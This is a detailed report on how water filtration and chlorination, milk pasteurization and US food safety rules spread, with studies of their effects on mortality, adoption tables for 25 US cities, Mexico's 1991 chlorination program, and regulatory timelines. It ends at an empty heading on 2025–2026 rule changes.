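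Anderson and colleagues found that limits on bacteria in milk had no detectable effect on deaths from any cause they examined, even though milk is an obvious possible source of disease because bacteria multiply quickly in it when it is warm. Tuberculosis testing of cows didn't measurably reduce even the kinds of tuberculosis that people often caught from milk. These results are only weak evidence against pasteurization, because the regression uses the date of a city's rule, which may differ by years from when most of its milk became safe. Some cities barely enforced their rules at first, and many dairies pasteurized without being legally required to.

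Komisarow's 2017 study of dairy farm inspections in 40 US cities gives slightly more support for milk regulation. According to Anderson and colleagues, she found that inspections cut deaths from diarrhea among one-year-olds by 14% but had no effect on infants or children aged two to four. It is hard to see why safer milk would help one-year-olds but not infants, many of whom also drank cow's milk. Because the study tested three age groups, the one positive result could also be due to chance.

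### Randomized trials of water treatment

Researchers can run randomized trials of water treatment in poorer countries, but deaths are too rare for most trials to measure the effect on them. If 1.7% of young children die each year, a trial would need to follow roughly 13,000 children in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a 25% reduction in deaths. Most trials instead ask parents whether their children have had diarrhea, and parents who know they have received a treatment may underreport cases.

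In *Water Treatment And Child Mortality*, Kremer, Luby and colleagues (2023) pooled data on deaths from 18 of the 52 water treatment trials they identified, often by asking the researchers for unpublished figures. They estimate that water treatment lowered the odds of death before age five by 24% to 27%, depending on the statistical method. With the simpler method, the 95% confidence interval is 7% to 37%. Allowing for differences between trials, they would expect a 23% reduction in a new trial.

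The first version of Kremer and colleagues' paper had 15 trials and a slightly larger estimate. It counted 509 deaths among about 25,000 children, and four of the trials had no deaths in at least one group, so each trial provided little information on its own. *Water Treatment and Child Mortality* (Haushofer, Kremer and colleagues, 2021), which has one of the larger single results, found that four years of free chlorine in rural Kenya cut deaths among children under five by 63%, or 1.4 percentage points. The interval runs from 0.3 to 2.5 points, and its upper end is larger than the share of children who died without chlorine.

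The pooled analysis has its own weaknesses. Two-thirds of the eligible trials supplied no data on deaths, although Kremer and colleagues found no sign that those trials' effects on diarrhea differed from the rest. Luby had also worked on six of the first 15 trials and Kremer on two. *Impact on childhood mortality of interventions to improve drinking water*, a wider analysis that includes sanitation, hygiene and some non-randomized studies, found a smaller reduction in the odds of death from any cause, 17%, and a 45% reduction in the odds of death from diarrhea. Both analyses still point to fewer deaths, as does research on Mexico's 1991 chlorination program. It therefore seems likely that the studies of American cities found no effect of chlorine mainly because of their own limits.

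Some of the treatments Kremer and colleagues consider are not passive. People who use a chlorine dispenser beside a well have to add a dose each time they fetch water, and only about 52% of those with access to Kenya's roughly 18,400 dispensers were doing so in 2020. A device that doses water automatically before it reaches the tap is passive. The pooled estimate includes every child whose family was assigned a treatment, whether or not the family used it, so automatic devices might prevent more deaths than the average treatment in the trials.

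## Adoption records for water treatment

Half of the 25 large American cities in the mortality studies began chlorinating their water within about five years of the first to do so. Filtration, a much older method, took about thirty years to reach half of these cities after a Massachusetts city showed that it prevented typhoid. Smaller towns adopted chlorine more slowly. About a quarter of the world's people still lack reliably safe water at home.

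### From London to Lawrence

Filtration began as a way to make water look better. The Chelsea Waterworks Company opened London's first large slow sand filter in 1829, when many Londoners were complaining about filthy Thames water and nobody knew that bacteria caused disease. Water in such a filter seeps through a thick bed of sand and a layer of gravel into drains underneath. The sand strains out dirt, and a living film on its surface removes most of the bacteria.

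London's other water companies had little reason to copy Chelsea's filters, because each had a near-monopoly in its own district. Parliament forced them to filter with the Metropolis Water Act of 1852, which followed the cholera epidemic of 1848–49. The act barred the companies from taking water from the tidal Thames and gave them until the end of 1855 to filter river water for household use. Filtration therefore took about 26 years to go from one company's practice to a requirement for all of them, and the companies did much of the work in the last three years. Parliament acted about thirty years before Robert Koch identified the cholera bacterium.

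American cities knew about London's filters but were slow to build their own. St. Louis sent the engineer James Kirkwood to study European filters in the 1860s, but it declined to build the plant he designed and did not begin filtering until 1915. Poughkeepsie, New York, opened a filter based on his work in 1872. Lawrence, Massachusetts, opened one in 1893 to prevent typhoid, and typhoid deaths there fell sharply. According to Anderson and colleagues, results like these helped public health experts persuade skeptical politicians that filters were worth the money.

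### The curves for 25 cities

Anderson and colleagues list the year in which each of the 25 cities began to filter and to chlorinate. Counting the cities in their list gives these totals:

| End of year | Filtering | Chlorinating | Doing at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1904 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1908 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| 1911 | 8 | 10 | 15 |
| 1913 | 9 | 14 | 18 |
| 1918 | 12 | 18 | 19 |
| 1923 | 14 | 23 | 23 |
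| 1928 | 16 | 25 | 25 |
| 1940 | 17 | 25 | 25 |

Jersey City was the first American city to chlorinate its water supply, in 1908. Chlorination overtook filtration in 1911. It reached 14 cities by 1913 and 23 by 1923, and Boston was the last city on the list to adopt it, in 1928. Filtration didn't reach half of the cities until 1923, and eight still had no filters in 1940.

These dates slightly overstate early coverage. Milwaukee, Philadelphia and Pittsburgh all started chlorinating in 1910, stopped after a few months, and started and stopped again before making it permanent. Counting only cities that had begun chlorinating permanently would lower the 1911 total from 10 to 8. Chicago began in 1912 but did not chlorinate all its water until 1917. Some cities also introduced filtration district by district. Philadelphia was filtering part of its supply by 1906 but did not provide filtered water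 to the whole city until February 1909.

The eight cities that had filters by 1909 all installed them before they used chlorine. The nine that built filters later were all chlorinating already. Detroit waited 10 years after it began chlorinating to add filters, Kansas City 17 and Milwaukee 29. Chlorine may have removed much of the pressure to build filters. If so, it gave these cities quick protection against typhoid but left them longer without a defense against parasites that chlorine doesn't kill.

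### Why chlorine spread faster

A city could begin chlorinating with very little equipment. Workers mixed bleaching powder with water into a thick paste and fed it into the supply, typically using 8 to 16 pounds of powder per million gallons. A city of 100,000 people who each used 100 gallons a day would have needed 80 to 160 pounds a day. Jersey City's water company built its chlorination plant and had it running in about three months.

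A filter plant needed land, large beds of sand, and often new basins and pumps. Mechanical filters, which clump dirt with chemicals and push water through much smaller beds, were cheaper to build and run and eventually replaced slow sand filters. Building them was still a major construction project that a city had to design, finance and defend politically.

Some cities skipped filters because they had found cleaner water. Boston, New York, Newark and Jersey City built aqueducts from reservoirs in protected watersheds. In 1914, San Francisco began building its Hetch Hetchy system of dams and aqueducts, which carries water more than 150 miles and first supplied the city in October 1934. Memphis drew on deep wells, and Rochester on lakes well outside the city. Chicago dug tunnels to reach cleaner water two and then four miles out in Lake Michigan, reversed its river to carry sewage away from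 the lake, and built no filters until 1947. Counting only the 17 cities with filters in 1940 therefore understates how many had done something about dirty water.

Distant sources were not always safe. Jersey City started receiving water from its new reservoir at Boonton in May 1904 and had to chlorinate it four years later. All the other cities with protected sources eventually chlorinated too, although several were among the last to do so. They could add chlorine without giving up their reservoirs, whereas a filter plant would have seemed to duplicate what they had already paid for.

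Chlorine's main disadvantage was that it could make water taste bad. It has a smell, and it reacts with some industrial pollutants to form compounds that make water taste medicinal even in tiny amounts. But a filter makes water clearer and often improves its taste, so residents could see the improvement they had paid for.

### Large cities and small towns

Only a third of all American waterworks used chlorine in 1939, eleven years after the last of the 25 large cities had adopted it. This estimate comes from the historian Martin Melosi, whom Anderson and colleagues cite. He attributes the low figure to problems with taste and odor.

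A third of waterworks could still have served most of the people with piped water. If a region had 10 large waterworks serving 50,000 people each and 90 small ones serving 2,000 each, and all the large ones and 23 of the small ones chlorinated, then 33% of waterworks would supply chlorinated water to 80% of the people. The real share of people in 1939 could have been higher or lower than 80%, but the figures for the 25 cities and the national estimate don't contradict each other.

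Taste probably isn't the whole explanation either, since water in Chicago and Cleveland could taste of chlorine too. Many small towns used well water, which looked clean and often was. A small town was also less likely to have a chemist to set the chlorine dose or a laboratory to show that the water needed treatment. And it would have seen few typhoid deaths in a year, so officials could more easily blame them on bad luck.

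Small and mid-sized communities could rarely afford to bring water from a distant reservoir, so those that depended on a dirty river were more likely than the largest cities to build a filtration plant.

### What made cities act

Epidemics often determined when cities began treating their water. Hamburg was already building filters when cholera killed about 8,600 people there in 1892. The city sped up the work and opened the filters the following May, about a year ahead of schedule. Lincoln, in England, began continuous chlorination during a typhoid epidemic in 1905, three years before Jersey City. But public fear can fade before a city acts, as it did before Philadelphia's council dropped its 1892 filter plan. Newark kept chlorine for rare emergencies from 1913 and didn't use it continuously until 1921. Epidemics seem to speed adoption most when a city already has a plan or can finish the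 work before people lose interest.

Jersey City's water was chlorinated because of a lawsuit. The city had contracted with a private company for "pure and wholesome" water from Boonton, then refused to pay the full price because it said the water was neither. In 1908 a judge found that heavy rain washed contamination into the reservoir a few times a year. He told the company to build sewers in the watershed or find some other remedy. John Leal, a physician who advised the company, chose chlorine, which was much cheaper than sewers, and the chlorination plant started up that September. The city objected to chemicals in its water, and the case went to a second trial. In May 1910 the court's special master ruled that chlorination made the water pure and wholesome.

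That ruling gave other cities legal cover for a practice many people regarded as adding poison to drinking water. Milwaukee began chlorinating in June 1910 and Philadelphia in December, but Indianapolis had started in 1909 and Pittsburgh in January 1910, both before the ruling. So the example of a large plant working every day probably mattered at least as much as the judgment.

Better equipment then made chlorine easier to use. Bleaching powder smelled, corroded equipment and lost strength in storage. Within about a decade of Jersey City's first dose, liquid chlorine in pressurized cylinders had largely replaced it. Liquid chlorine was cheaper, and chlorinators that controlled the flow of gas came onto the market around 1913, letting operators set the dose more precisely. These improvements can't explain the first wave, because ten of the 25 cities had already started by 1911, but they would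 have helped places with fewer staff.

Credit mattered more for filters, because a city pays for a filter plant at the start and gets the benefit over decades, so it usually has to borrow. Cutler and Miller argued in 2006 that the growth of the municipal bond market was a major reason why American cities could build large public waterworks around 1900. Money wasn't enough in Pittsburgh, where voters approved bonds for a filter plant in 1899 but political fights held up construction. Filtered water reached the central part of the city by October 1908 and the South Side in 1909, but it didn't reach the North Side, which Pittsburgh had annexed in 1907, until 1914.

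The federal government set its first bacterial standard for drinking water in October 1914. It allowed roughly two coliform bacteria, a sign of fecal contamination, per 100 milliliters, and it applied only to water that railroads, ships and other carriers served to passengers traveling between states. Cities that supplied railroads had a reason to meet the standard even though it did not legally bind them.

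The standard came too late to have started the spread of chlorine in large cities. Fifteen of the 25 were chlorinating by the end of 1914. Adoption slowed after the standard appeared, with only five more cities starting over the next six years. Of the ten cities not yet chlorinating at the end of 1914, four already had filters, and most of the others had wells or distant sources they trusted. The standard may have had more influence on smaller railroad towns, but the city list can't show that.

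### US drinking water law since 1974

For sixty years, federal drinking water standards bound only interstate carriers, although many states adopted versions of them. A 1969 federal survey found that only about 60% of the water systems it examined met all the standards. More than half of the treatment plants had major shortcomings in disinfection, clarification or water pressure. Reports of industrial chemicals in water from the lower Mississippi added to the pressure on Congress.

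The Safe Drinking Water Act of 1974 gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) power to set national standards for every public water system with at least 15 connections or 25 regular users. This brought small towns under the same law as large cities. The act did not immediately require all systems to filter or chlorinate their water.

Congress told the EPA in 1986 to write that requirement. The resulting Surface Water Treatment Rule of 1989 required public systems that used rivers, lakes or reservoirs to disinfect their water, and to filter it unless the source was very clean and well protected. Treatment had to reduce *Giardia* by 3 logs and viruses by 4 logs. The rule came 81 years after Jersey City began chlorinating and 96 years after Lawrence opened its filter. New York, Boston and San Francisco, three of the cities that had no filters in 1940, still deliver mostly unfiltered water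 because their sources are well protected.

Later rules dealt with the chlorine-resistant parasite *Cryptosporidium*. In 1998, five years after the Milwaukee outbreak, the EPA required filtered systems serving at least 10,000 people to remove 99% of it. A similar rule for smaller systems followed in 2002. A 2006 rule required more treatment where the source water contained more of the parasite, and required unfiltered systems to treat for it. New York responded by building a large ultraviolet plant.

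These laws mostly extended protection that large cities already had. The last systems to adopt a treatment were often ones that would not have done so voluntarily, so the adoption lag is much longer for the country as a whole than for the 25 cities in the curves.

### Mexico's 1991 chlorination drive

Mexico chlorinated the water of 22 million more people in about six months. It was responding to cholera, which appeared in Peru in January 1991 and spread quickly through Latin America. Peru had registered 266,763 probable cases by September, according to *Drivers of the progress achieved by Peru in reducing childhood diarrhoea mortality*.

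The Mexican government regarded the epidemic as a threat to national security, as *Cholera in Mexico* (2006) recounts. President Carlos Salinas de Gortari launched Programa Agua Limpia, the clean water program, on 5 April. Equihua and Jiménez (1991), in *Las enfermedades diarreicas*, a government training manual, list its four aims:

- disinfect the water in every distribution system;
- stop farmers from irrigating vegetables that people eat raw with untreated sewage;
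- make sure that ice and bottled water were safe;
- keep sewage treatment plants working properly.

Mexico started its program in response to a cholera epidemic abroad, before it had any known cases. A laboratory received the first suspected Mexican sample on 17 June, ten weeks after the launch, and by 29 July the authorities had acknowledged 226 cases in four states.

#### How coverage rose so quickly

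Bhalotra, Diaz-Cayeros and colleagues (2021), in *Urban Water Disinfection and Mortality Decline in Lower-Income Countries*, report that the share of the urban population with disinfected water rose from 58% to over 90%. The share of the whole population rose from 42% to 72%, or from 39 million people to 61 million. They say this took six months in one passage and 18 months in another, either of which would be very fast. Another 8 million people gained disinfected water by 1994.

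Most of the growth came in small and medium-sized towns, because cities with more than 500,000 people already chlorinated their water. Mexico extended chlorination to these towns within a year or two, whereas American law took most of a century to extend it to small waterworks. Mexico had a new national water commission in charge, a method engineers had used for eighty years, and a visible threat.

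Mexico also had the pipes already, so the program could add chlorine without greatly extending the water or sewer networks. According to Bhalotra and colleagues, the number of treatment plants rose from 250 to nearly 15,000, but most of these must have been simple dosing points, because *Agua*, a chapter of Mexican environmental statistics, counts only 356 purification plants in 1995. The working purification plants handled 29% of the water supplied, whereas Mexico could disinfect 95%. The program also increased the number of places where staff tested the water for remaining chlorine, from 200 to more than 100,000.

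Piped water spread far more slowly. *Servicios de Agua Potable y Alcantarillado*, a report by Conagua, the national water commission, gives the share of people with piped water as 78.4% in 1990, 84.6% in 1995 and 96.1% in 2020. In rural areas the share rose from 51% in 1990 to 89% in 2020. *A Clear Solution for Dirty Water* cites a Pan American Health Organization estimate that building the municipal water systems needed across the region would take more than a decade and about $200 billion.

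#### What it did to deaths

Deaths from intestinal infections in Mexico fell 57%, from 22,196 in 1990 to 9,585 in 1995, according to *Agua*. The program can't be credited with the entire drop, because such deaths had been falling since well before 1991, partly due to oral rehydration salts, a cheap treatment for diarrhea.

To separate the program's effect from the earlier trend, Bhalotra and colleagues compared young children's deaths from diarrhea in small and medium-sized towns with their deaths from respiratory infections, and then with deaths from birth complications and congenital conditions. They also compared diarrhea deaths in these towns with those in 16 municipalities containing large cities that already had chlorine. They estimate that the program cut diarrhea deaths among children under five by 45% to 67% by 1995, preventing about 9,100 to 16,400 deaths over five years.

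Comparing diseases can't separate the effect of chlorine from that of the extra rehydration salts the program provided, because the salts help only children with diarrhea. Comparing towns with large cities can, because both received the salts, but 16 municipalities is a small sample, and the result is no longer statistically significant if the analysis allows for similarities between towns in the same state. This comparison also implies that the program cut child deaths from all causes by 83%, which is hard to believe because diarrhea caused only about a fifth of them. The researchers suspect that death rates in large and small cities were already following different trends. The comparison with respiratory infections gives the lowest estimate, 45%, which is probably the safest to use.

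An earlier version of the study, *Municipal Water Disinfection and Mortality Decline in Developing Countries*, estimated that over 23,000 deaths were prevented a year. That is more than the number of Mexicans of all ages who died of intestinal infections in 1990, so the published figure should replace the earlier one.

The benefit depended on sewers. Bhalotra and colleagues estimate that diarrhea deaths fell by 90% in towns with extensive sewer networks but by only 50% in those with the least. This agrees with Alsan and Goldin's findings in Massachusetts. Towns with more piped water did not benefit more, even though the chlorine traveled through the pipes. One possible reason is that larger networks tended to be older, and older pipes may have let dirt back in through cracks, especially when the pressure dropped. Chlorine remaining in the water gives some protection, but dirt uses it up.

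*Cholera in Mexico* reports that the country's incidence stayed below 18 cases per 100,000 people, that most cases were in rural areas, and that the last came in 2001. Peru's count for 1991 works out to roughly 1,200 per 100,000. The difference is large, but Peru had no warning, and Mexico was also tracking cases and teaching people about hygiene. No study has isolated how much of the difference was due to chlorine.

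### Coverage today

In 2024, 2.1 billion people, about one in four, lacked what the United Nations calls safely managed drinking water, according to UNICEF's *Fast facts* (2025). Safely managed water must be free from contamination, available when people need it and located on the premises where they live. The category includes households with a clean private well and excludes those that fetch chlorinated water from a public tap, so it doesn't measure how many people have chlorinated or filtered water.

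About 2.2 billion people gained safely managed water between 2000 and 2024, according to the WHO/UNICEF Joint Monitoring Programme's *Progress on household drinking water, sanitation and hygiene 2000-2024* (2025). But the world's population grew by 2 billion over the same period, from 6.2 billion to 8.2 billion. By these figures, coverage rose from about 63% to 74%, less than half a percentage point a year, and the number of people without safely managed water fell only from about 2.3 billion to 2.1 billion.

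Rural coverage rose from 50% to 60% between 2015 and 2024, while UNICEF describes urban coverage as stagnant. In countries and regions classed as fragile, where governments are least able to cope with shocks, coverage is 38 percentage points lower than elsewhere. A program like Mexico's could help towns whose pipes carry untreated water, but it would do little for the 106 million people who drink straight from rivers, lakes and other surface sources.

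## Adoption records for milk pasteurization and food safety rules

Pasteurization and water chlorination spread through large American cities at about the same time, and both reached small towns much later. But a city usually had only one or two waterworks to change, while its milk came from thousands of farms and dealers, any of whom could refuse, sue or ask the state legislature for help.

### From wine to city milk

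In 1863 Louis Pasteur used heat to stop wine and beer from spoiling, according to *Effect of Heat Pasteurization and Sterilization on Milk Safety*. Danish dairies later adopted the method for milk, partly to avoid spreading tuberculosis, and a dairy company installed the first American equipment in Bloomfield, New Jersey, in 1891. *Milk Pasteurization and Mortality* (Feigenbaum, Hoehn-Velasco and Wahlers, 2026) reports that dealers in Cincinnati, New York, Philadelphia and Chicago were selling pasteurized milk just before 1900. Heated milk kept longer, so dealers had a reason to pasteurize before any law required it.

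City milk was dangerous largely because it traveled so far. New York's milk came from 44,000 farms in six states, some as far as 400 miles away. It traveled without refrigeration and was two or three days old when customers got it. A single worker who carried typhoid without symptoms could contaminate it anywhere along the way.

The share of New York's milk that was pasteurized rose from almost none in 1905 to 60% by the mid-1910s and 100% by 1917. Boston went from almost none to over 80% by 1915 without a pasteurization law. Detroit dealers, by contrast, pasteurized no more than about 10% of the milk until the city made the process compulsory in 1915, after which they pasteurized all of it. By the mid-1920s, according to Anderson and colleagues, most American cities with more than 100,000 people reported that over 90% of their milk was pasteurized.

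Smaller places were far behind, as a 1936 survey that Feigenbaum and colleagues cite shows.

| Population | Share of milk pasteurized in 1936 |
|---|---|
| Over 500,000 | more than 97% |
| 100,000 to 499,000 | 86% |
| 25,000 to 99,000 | 72% |
| 10,000 to 25,000 | 58% |
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 25% |

Pasteurization therefore took about 35 years to go from the first American equipment to 90% coverage in most large cities. After 45 years, coverage in the smallest towns surveyed had reached only a quarter. By then, most milkborne outbreaks were happening in towns of fewer than 10,000 people.

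### Why bacterial limits worked

Boston's Board of Health set the first American limit on bacteria in milk in 1905, at 500,000 per cubic centimeter. People scoffed at it, according to Anderson and colleagues, but other cities copied it. By 1940, 24 of the 25 large cities in their study had a limit.

The limit did not require heating, but most dealers found it easier to meet with a pasteurizer than with raw milk. Milk that left a farm with 10,000 bacteria per cubic centimeter would exceed the limit after only six doublings, and bacteria in warm milk had days to multiply. Selling raw milk therefore meant keeping every farm clean and every can cold, whereas a pasteurizer at one city plant could kill 99% of the bacteria, reducing even five million per cubic centimeter to 50,000. Pasteurization also made enforcement easier, because an inspector could take a sample in the city without visiting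 hundreds of farms.

Nine of the 25 cities made pasteurization an even easier choice by exempting pasteurized milk from the bacterial limit, and eight did so by exempting it from the rule that milk must come from cows tested for tuberculosis. Farmers with clean, healthy herds could still sell raw milk, so they had less reason to oppose these rules than a ban.

A bacterial limit applies to the total count of bacteria, most of them harmless, so milk with a low count could still carry typhoid from an infected milker. Cities also differed greatly in how well they could check milk. In 1936, cities with more than 500,000 people employed an average of 28 full-time milk inspectors, while those with 100,000 to 500,000 employed fewer than four.

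By 1936, 135 cities had achieved full pasteurization, but only 65 required it for all milk. Feigenbaum and colleagues compared 38 cities that passed pasteurization ordinances, many with exemptions, to cities that didn't, and found that the ordinances cut typhoid deaths by 34%. Excluding cities that had also improved their water treatment lowered the figure to 21%, which is probably the safer estimate. They found little effect on infant deaths, perhaps because many parents already boiled babies' milk or bought it pasteurized. If so, the mandates mainly protected older children and adults, for whom families had not been taking these precautions.

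### The opposition, and what happened in Illinois

Opponents said that heating milk spoiled its taste, made it harder to digest and caused scurvy. They were partly right about scurvy, since heat destroys some of the vitamin C in milk, and health officials told parents to give children oranges. Some reformers also worried that farmers would neglect hygiene if pasteurization could make dirty milk safe, and observers at the time found some evidence of this.

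These reformers preferred "certified" milk, raw milk from closely inspected farms. It cost nearly twice as much as other milk, so few families could afford it. Hygiene also cannot fully replace pasteurization. *Foodborne illness outbreaks linked to unpasteurised milk*, a study of American outbreaks from 1998 to 2018, notes that strict sanitation may lower the risk of contamination but does not eliminate it.

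Farmers fought hardest against testing their cows for tuberculosis. They faced the possible slaughter of up to a quarter of the cattle in Illinois. In 1908 Chicago passed an ordinance requiring tuberculin tests, which reveal the disease in cattle that look healthy. Milk from herds that failed had to be pasteurized, a concession to give farmers time to replace infected animals.

Lawsuits against city milk laws almost always failed, according to *Tuberculous Cattle Trust* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2004). In 1913 the US Supreme Court confirmed that Milwaukee could require tests of cows kept outside the city. Dairy farmers around Elgin, west of Chicago, did better in the state legislature, where Edward Shurtleff, the Speaker of the Illinois House, chaired a committee to investigate tuberculin testing and pasteurization. The *Chicago Tribune* reported that most of its ten members came from the districts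 with the most to lose, and that people called Shurtleff "the attorney of the Elgin interests".

In January 1911 the McHenry Plaindealer (1911) printed the committee's findings for its dairy-farming readers. The committee said that cattle stopped reacting to tuberculin after two or three injections, and that the public "has been greatly and unnecessarily alarmed". The claim about repeated injections was partly fair, since Olmstead and Rhode agree that dishonest sellers used earlier doses to hide infections. But the committee also estimated that milk had caused only 16 or 17 tuberculosis deaths among Chicago's young children in 1906. The estimate was this low partly because the committee assumed that none of the 95 deaths from tuberculous meningitis came from cattle, although bovine tuberculosis can cause meningitis.

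The legislature then made it illegal for any Illinois city to require the test. The law, which the McHenry Plaindealer's *The Dairy Question* (1912) quotes in full, made all such ordinances "void and of no effect". It canceled the main part of Chicago's 1908 ordinance, including, in practice, the pasteurization clause, which depended on test results. The city could still require pasteurization on other grounds.

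In August 1912, Chicago passed an ordinance requiring that, from January 1914, milk either come from tested and inspected herds or be pasteurized. Farmers hated the test and could avoid it by accepting pasteurization. The earlier law that dairy interests had won probably helped pasteurization by weakening its main rival, testing.

Gustave Koy, a milk dealer, sued to stop the new ordinance. He already pasteurized his milk and didn't dispute that the city could make him do it. He objected to the required recording thermometer, which cost $45 to $220 with its fittings and had to keep its record in a locked chamber controlled by the health commissioner. Koy said such devices were unreliable and of no benefit to him. Justice Dunn of the Illinois Supreme Court replied in 1914 that the purpose was to protect the public from bad milk, and that a city with the power to require pasteurization could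 also require proof of it.

About 85% of Chicago's milk was pasteurized once the rule took effect. The rest followed in 1916, when the health commissioner, alarmed by polio, ordered dealers to pasteurize all milk. The city kept the order, though milk was probably never a major route for polio. *Pure Milk Is Better Than Purified Milk* (2007), a history of these eight years, argues that the policy grew out of bargaining between interest groups, conflict with the state and changes in how inspectors worked, rather than a single, clear decision to pasteurize.

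The ban on testing did harm. By 1910, 34 states required tests for dairy and breeding cattle brought in from elsewhere, but Illinois did not, so dealers sent infected cows there. The largest dealer near Elgin sold about 20,000 cattle a year to farmers across the country, and roughly half had tuberculosis. In 1925, Illinois again let its cities require the test.

### From city ordinances to national rules

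In 1924 the US Public Health Service published a model milk ordinance that any city, county or state could adopt. Alabama was the first state to do so, according to the Alabama Department of Public Health's *A Centennial of Safe Milk* (2024). A shared standard helped dairies that sold in several places and spared small towns from writing their own rules. The current version covers everything from the layout of milking areas to workers' health and pasteurizer testing, according to FDA's *Keeping Your Milk Safe*.

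Because adoption was voluntary, compulsory pasteurization came much later. In 1948, Michigan became the first state to require it for all dairy products (Mungai, Behravesh and Gould, 2015, *Increased Outbreaks Associated with Nonpasteurized Milk, United States, 2007–2012*). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) banned interstate sales of raw milk in 1987, 79 years after Chicago's first ordinance, and only after a consumer group sued it for failing to act. The ban exempts some aged cheeses, and it doesn't apply to milk that stays within one state, because the FDA's power covers only interstate commerce (*Mycobacterium avium ssp. paratuberculosis in the Food Supply*).

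Britain adopted pasteurization more slowly than America's large cities. London's big dairies pasteurized most of their milk by the 1930s, but people in smaller towns still drank much of theirs raw, and bovine tuberculosis killed roughly 2,500 people a year. In 1938 the government proposed letting towns make pasteurization compulsory, then dropped the bill within weeks. Many small farmers delivered their own milk and feared they would have to buy equipment or sell to a large dairy. Parliament passed a law in 1949 that let ministers restrict sales to pasteurized, sterilized or tuberculosis-tested milk, one area at a time. Ministers took until the early 1960s to extend these restrictions to nearly all of England. Scotland banned sales of raw drinking milk in 1983, but farms in England can still sell it directly to customers.

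In 1927 a typhoid carrier contaminated milk in Montreal, and 5,110 people fell ill. Neighboring Ontario banned raw milk sales in 1938, and Canada's national government followed in 1991, according to *Public health risks of raw milk consumption*, 64 years after the outbreak.

### The food laws of 1906

Federal law on other foods began with two acts that President Theodore Roosevelt signed on 30 June 1906. The Meat Inspection Act put government inspectors in slaughterhouses that sold across state lines. The Pure Food and Drug Act banned adulterated or mislabeled food and medicine from interstate trade.

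Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*, which described filthy Chicago meatpacking plants, came out as a book in February 1906. Congress responded within about four months. Meat shipped between states had to pass inspection starting that October, and the food and drug law took effect in January 1907.

Much of the work behind this rapid change had already been done. Campaigners had been bringing pure food bills to Congress since 1879, and the Department of Agriculture had been inspecting some meat since the early 1890s, mainly to satisfy foreign buyers. Large packers also came to accept inspection because a government stamp helped them sell abroad. The scandal got a plan through Congress that others had spent decades preparing, much as cholera sped up work on the filters Hamburg was already building.

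Before the Wholesome Meat Act of 1967, federal inspection didn't cover meat sold within a single state. The act required states to match the federal standard or turn inspection over to the federal government. Inspectors also relied on sight, touch and smell, which can reveal a diseased carcass but not bacteria on a healthy-looking one.

### Hamburgers and hazard analysis

In January 1993 doctors in Washington State noticed a cluster of children with bloody diarrhea. The children had eaten undercooked hamburgers from the restaurant chain Jack in the Box. Inspectors had passed the meat, but it contained O157:H7, a dangerous strain of the bacterium *E. coli*. More than 700 people in four states fell ill and four children died.

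The Department of Agriculture responded in 1994 by making it illegal to sell ground beef containing that strain. In July 1996 it issued a rule requiring all federally inspected meat and poultry plants to use Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). The food company Pillsbury had developed this method in the 1960s with NASA and the US Army to make food for astronauts. Testing enough finished meals to be sure they were safe would have used up most of them, so the company controlled the production process instead.

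The method has seven steps. Pasteurization makes a convenient example, although dairies follow their own rules:

1. **Analyze the hazards.** Staff go through each stage of production, list what could make the food unsafe, and decide which hazards need control. In raw milk, the main one is harmful bacteria.
2. **Find the critical control points.** These are the stages at which the plant can prevent or remove a hazard. For bacteria in milk, the pasteurizer is the obvious one.
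3. **Set critical limits.** Each control point needs a measurable limit, such as 161 °F for 15 seconds.
4. **Monitor them.** A thermometer records the temperature of the milk throughout the run.
5. **Plan corrective action.** If the milk is too cool, a valve sends it back to be heated again.
6. **Verify the system.** Staff check the thermometer against a more accurate one and review whether the whole plan still works.
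7. **Keep records.** An inspector can then see what happened on days when nobody from the government was there.

Chicago's milk ordinance had demanded a temperature limit, continuous monitoring and locked records 84 years earlier.

HACCP protects people who eat hamburgers less than people who drink milk, because a plant that sells raw beef has no step equivalent to pasteurization. The plant can chill the meat, wash carcasses and test samples, but some bacteria may survive, so the protection still depends partly on an active step, cooking the patty properly.

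Plants with at least 500 workers had to comply by January 1998, those with 10 to 499 by January 1999 and the smallest by January 2000. The rule also limited how often *Salmonella* could be found in a plant's products. A Texas beef company that exceeded the limits sued, and in 2001 a federal appeals court ruled that the department couldn't shut a plant down just for exceeding them. Boston's bacterial limit had worked because dealers who exceeded it risked losing their market, but after the 2001 ruling, plants that exceeded the *Salmonella* limits faced a much smaller threat.

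### The 2011 act and its deadlines

The Department of Agriculture regulates meat and poultry, while the FDA regulates most other food. Contaminated spinach in 2006, peanut products in 2008 and 2009 and eggs in 2010 convinced Congress that the FDA's rules were too weak. The Food Safety Modernization Act, which President Barack Obama signed on 4 January 2011, required most food factories to analyze hazards and control them before anyone got sick. It also covered fruit and vegetable growing, imports and tracing food through the supply chain. Small farmers won an exemption for many producers with sales below $500,000 who sell mostly to local customers.

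Congress told the FDA to finish several of the main rules within about 18 months. The first proposals spent more than a year in White House review, and the FDA published them in January 2013. The Center for Food Safety, an advocacy group, had already sued, and a settlement set new deadlines in 2015 and 2016 for the final rules.

Some food safety rules took much longer. The FDA issued its first standards for irrigation water in 2015, postponed them after growers called them unworkable, and replaced them in 2024. It finished the rule on tracing high-risk foods in November 2022 and set a compliance date of January 2026, but in March 2025 it announced a 30-month delay.

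| Measure | Trigger | Law or authority | Last compliance date | Trigger to full compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal meat inspection | *The Jungle*, February 1906 | Act, June 1906 | October 1906 | 8 months |
| Pure Food and Drug Act | *The Jungle*, February 1906 | Act, June 1906 | January 1907 | 11 months |
| HACCP for meat and poultry | Hamburger outbreak, January 1993 | Rule, July 1996 | January 2000 | 7 years |
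| Hazard controls in food factories | Spinach outbreak, September 2006 | Act, January 2011; rule, September 2015 | September 2018 | 12 years |
| Irrigation water on produce farms | Spinach outbreak, September 2006 | Act, January 2011; current rule, May 2024 | April 2027 | 21 years |
| Tracing high-risk foods | Spinach outbreak, September 2006 | Act, January 2011; rule, November 2022 | July 2028 | 22 years |

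These totals depend on which event starts the count. Counting from the first pure food bill in 1879 would lengthen the 11-month total to 28 years. For the 2011 act, however, the slowest part came after Congress voted. The FDA issued the hazard rule for factories more than four and a half years after the act and gave them up to three more years to comply. The tracing rule will have taken more than 17 years from signature to compliance if the FDA keeps to its latest date.

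### Loosened and delayed rules in 2025 and 2026

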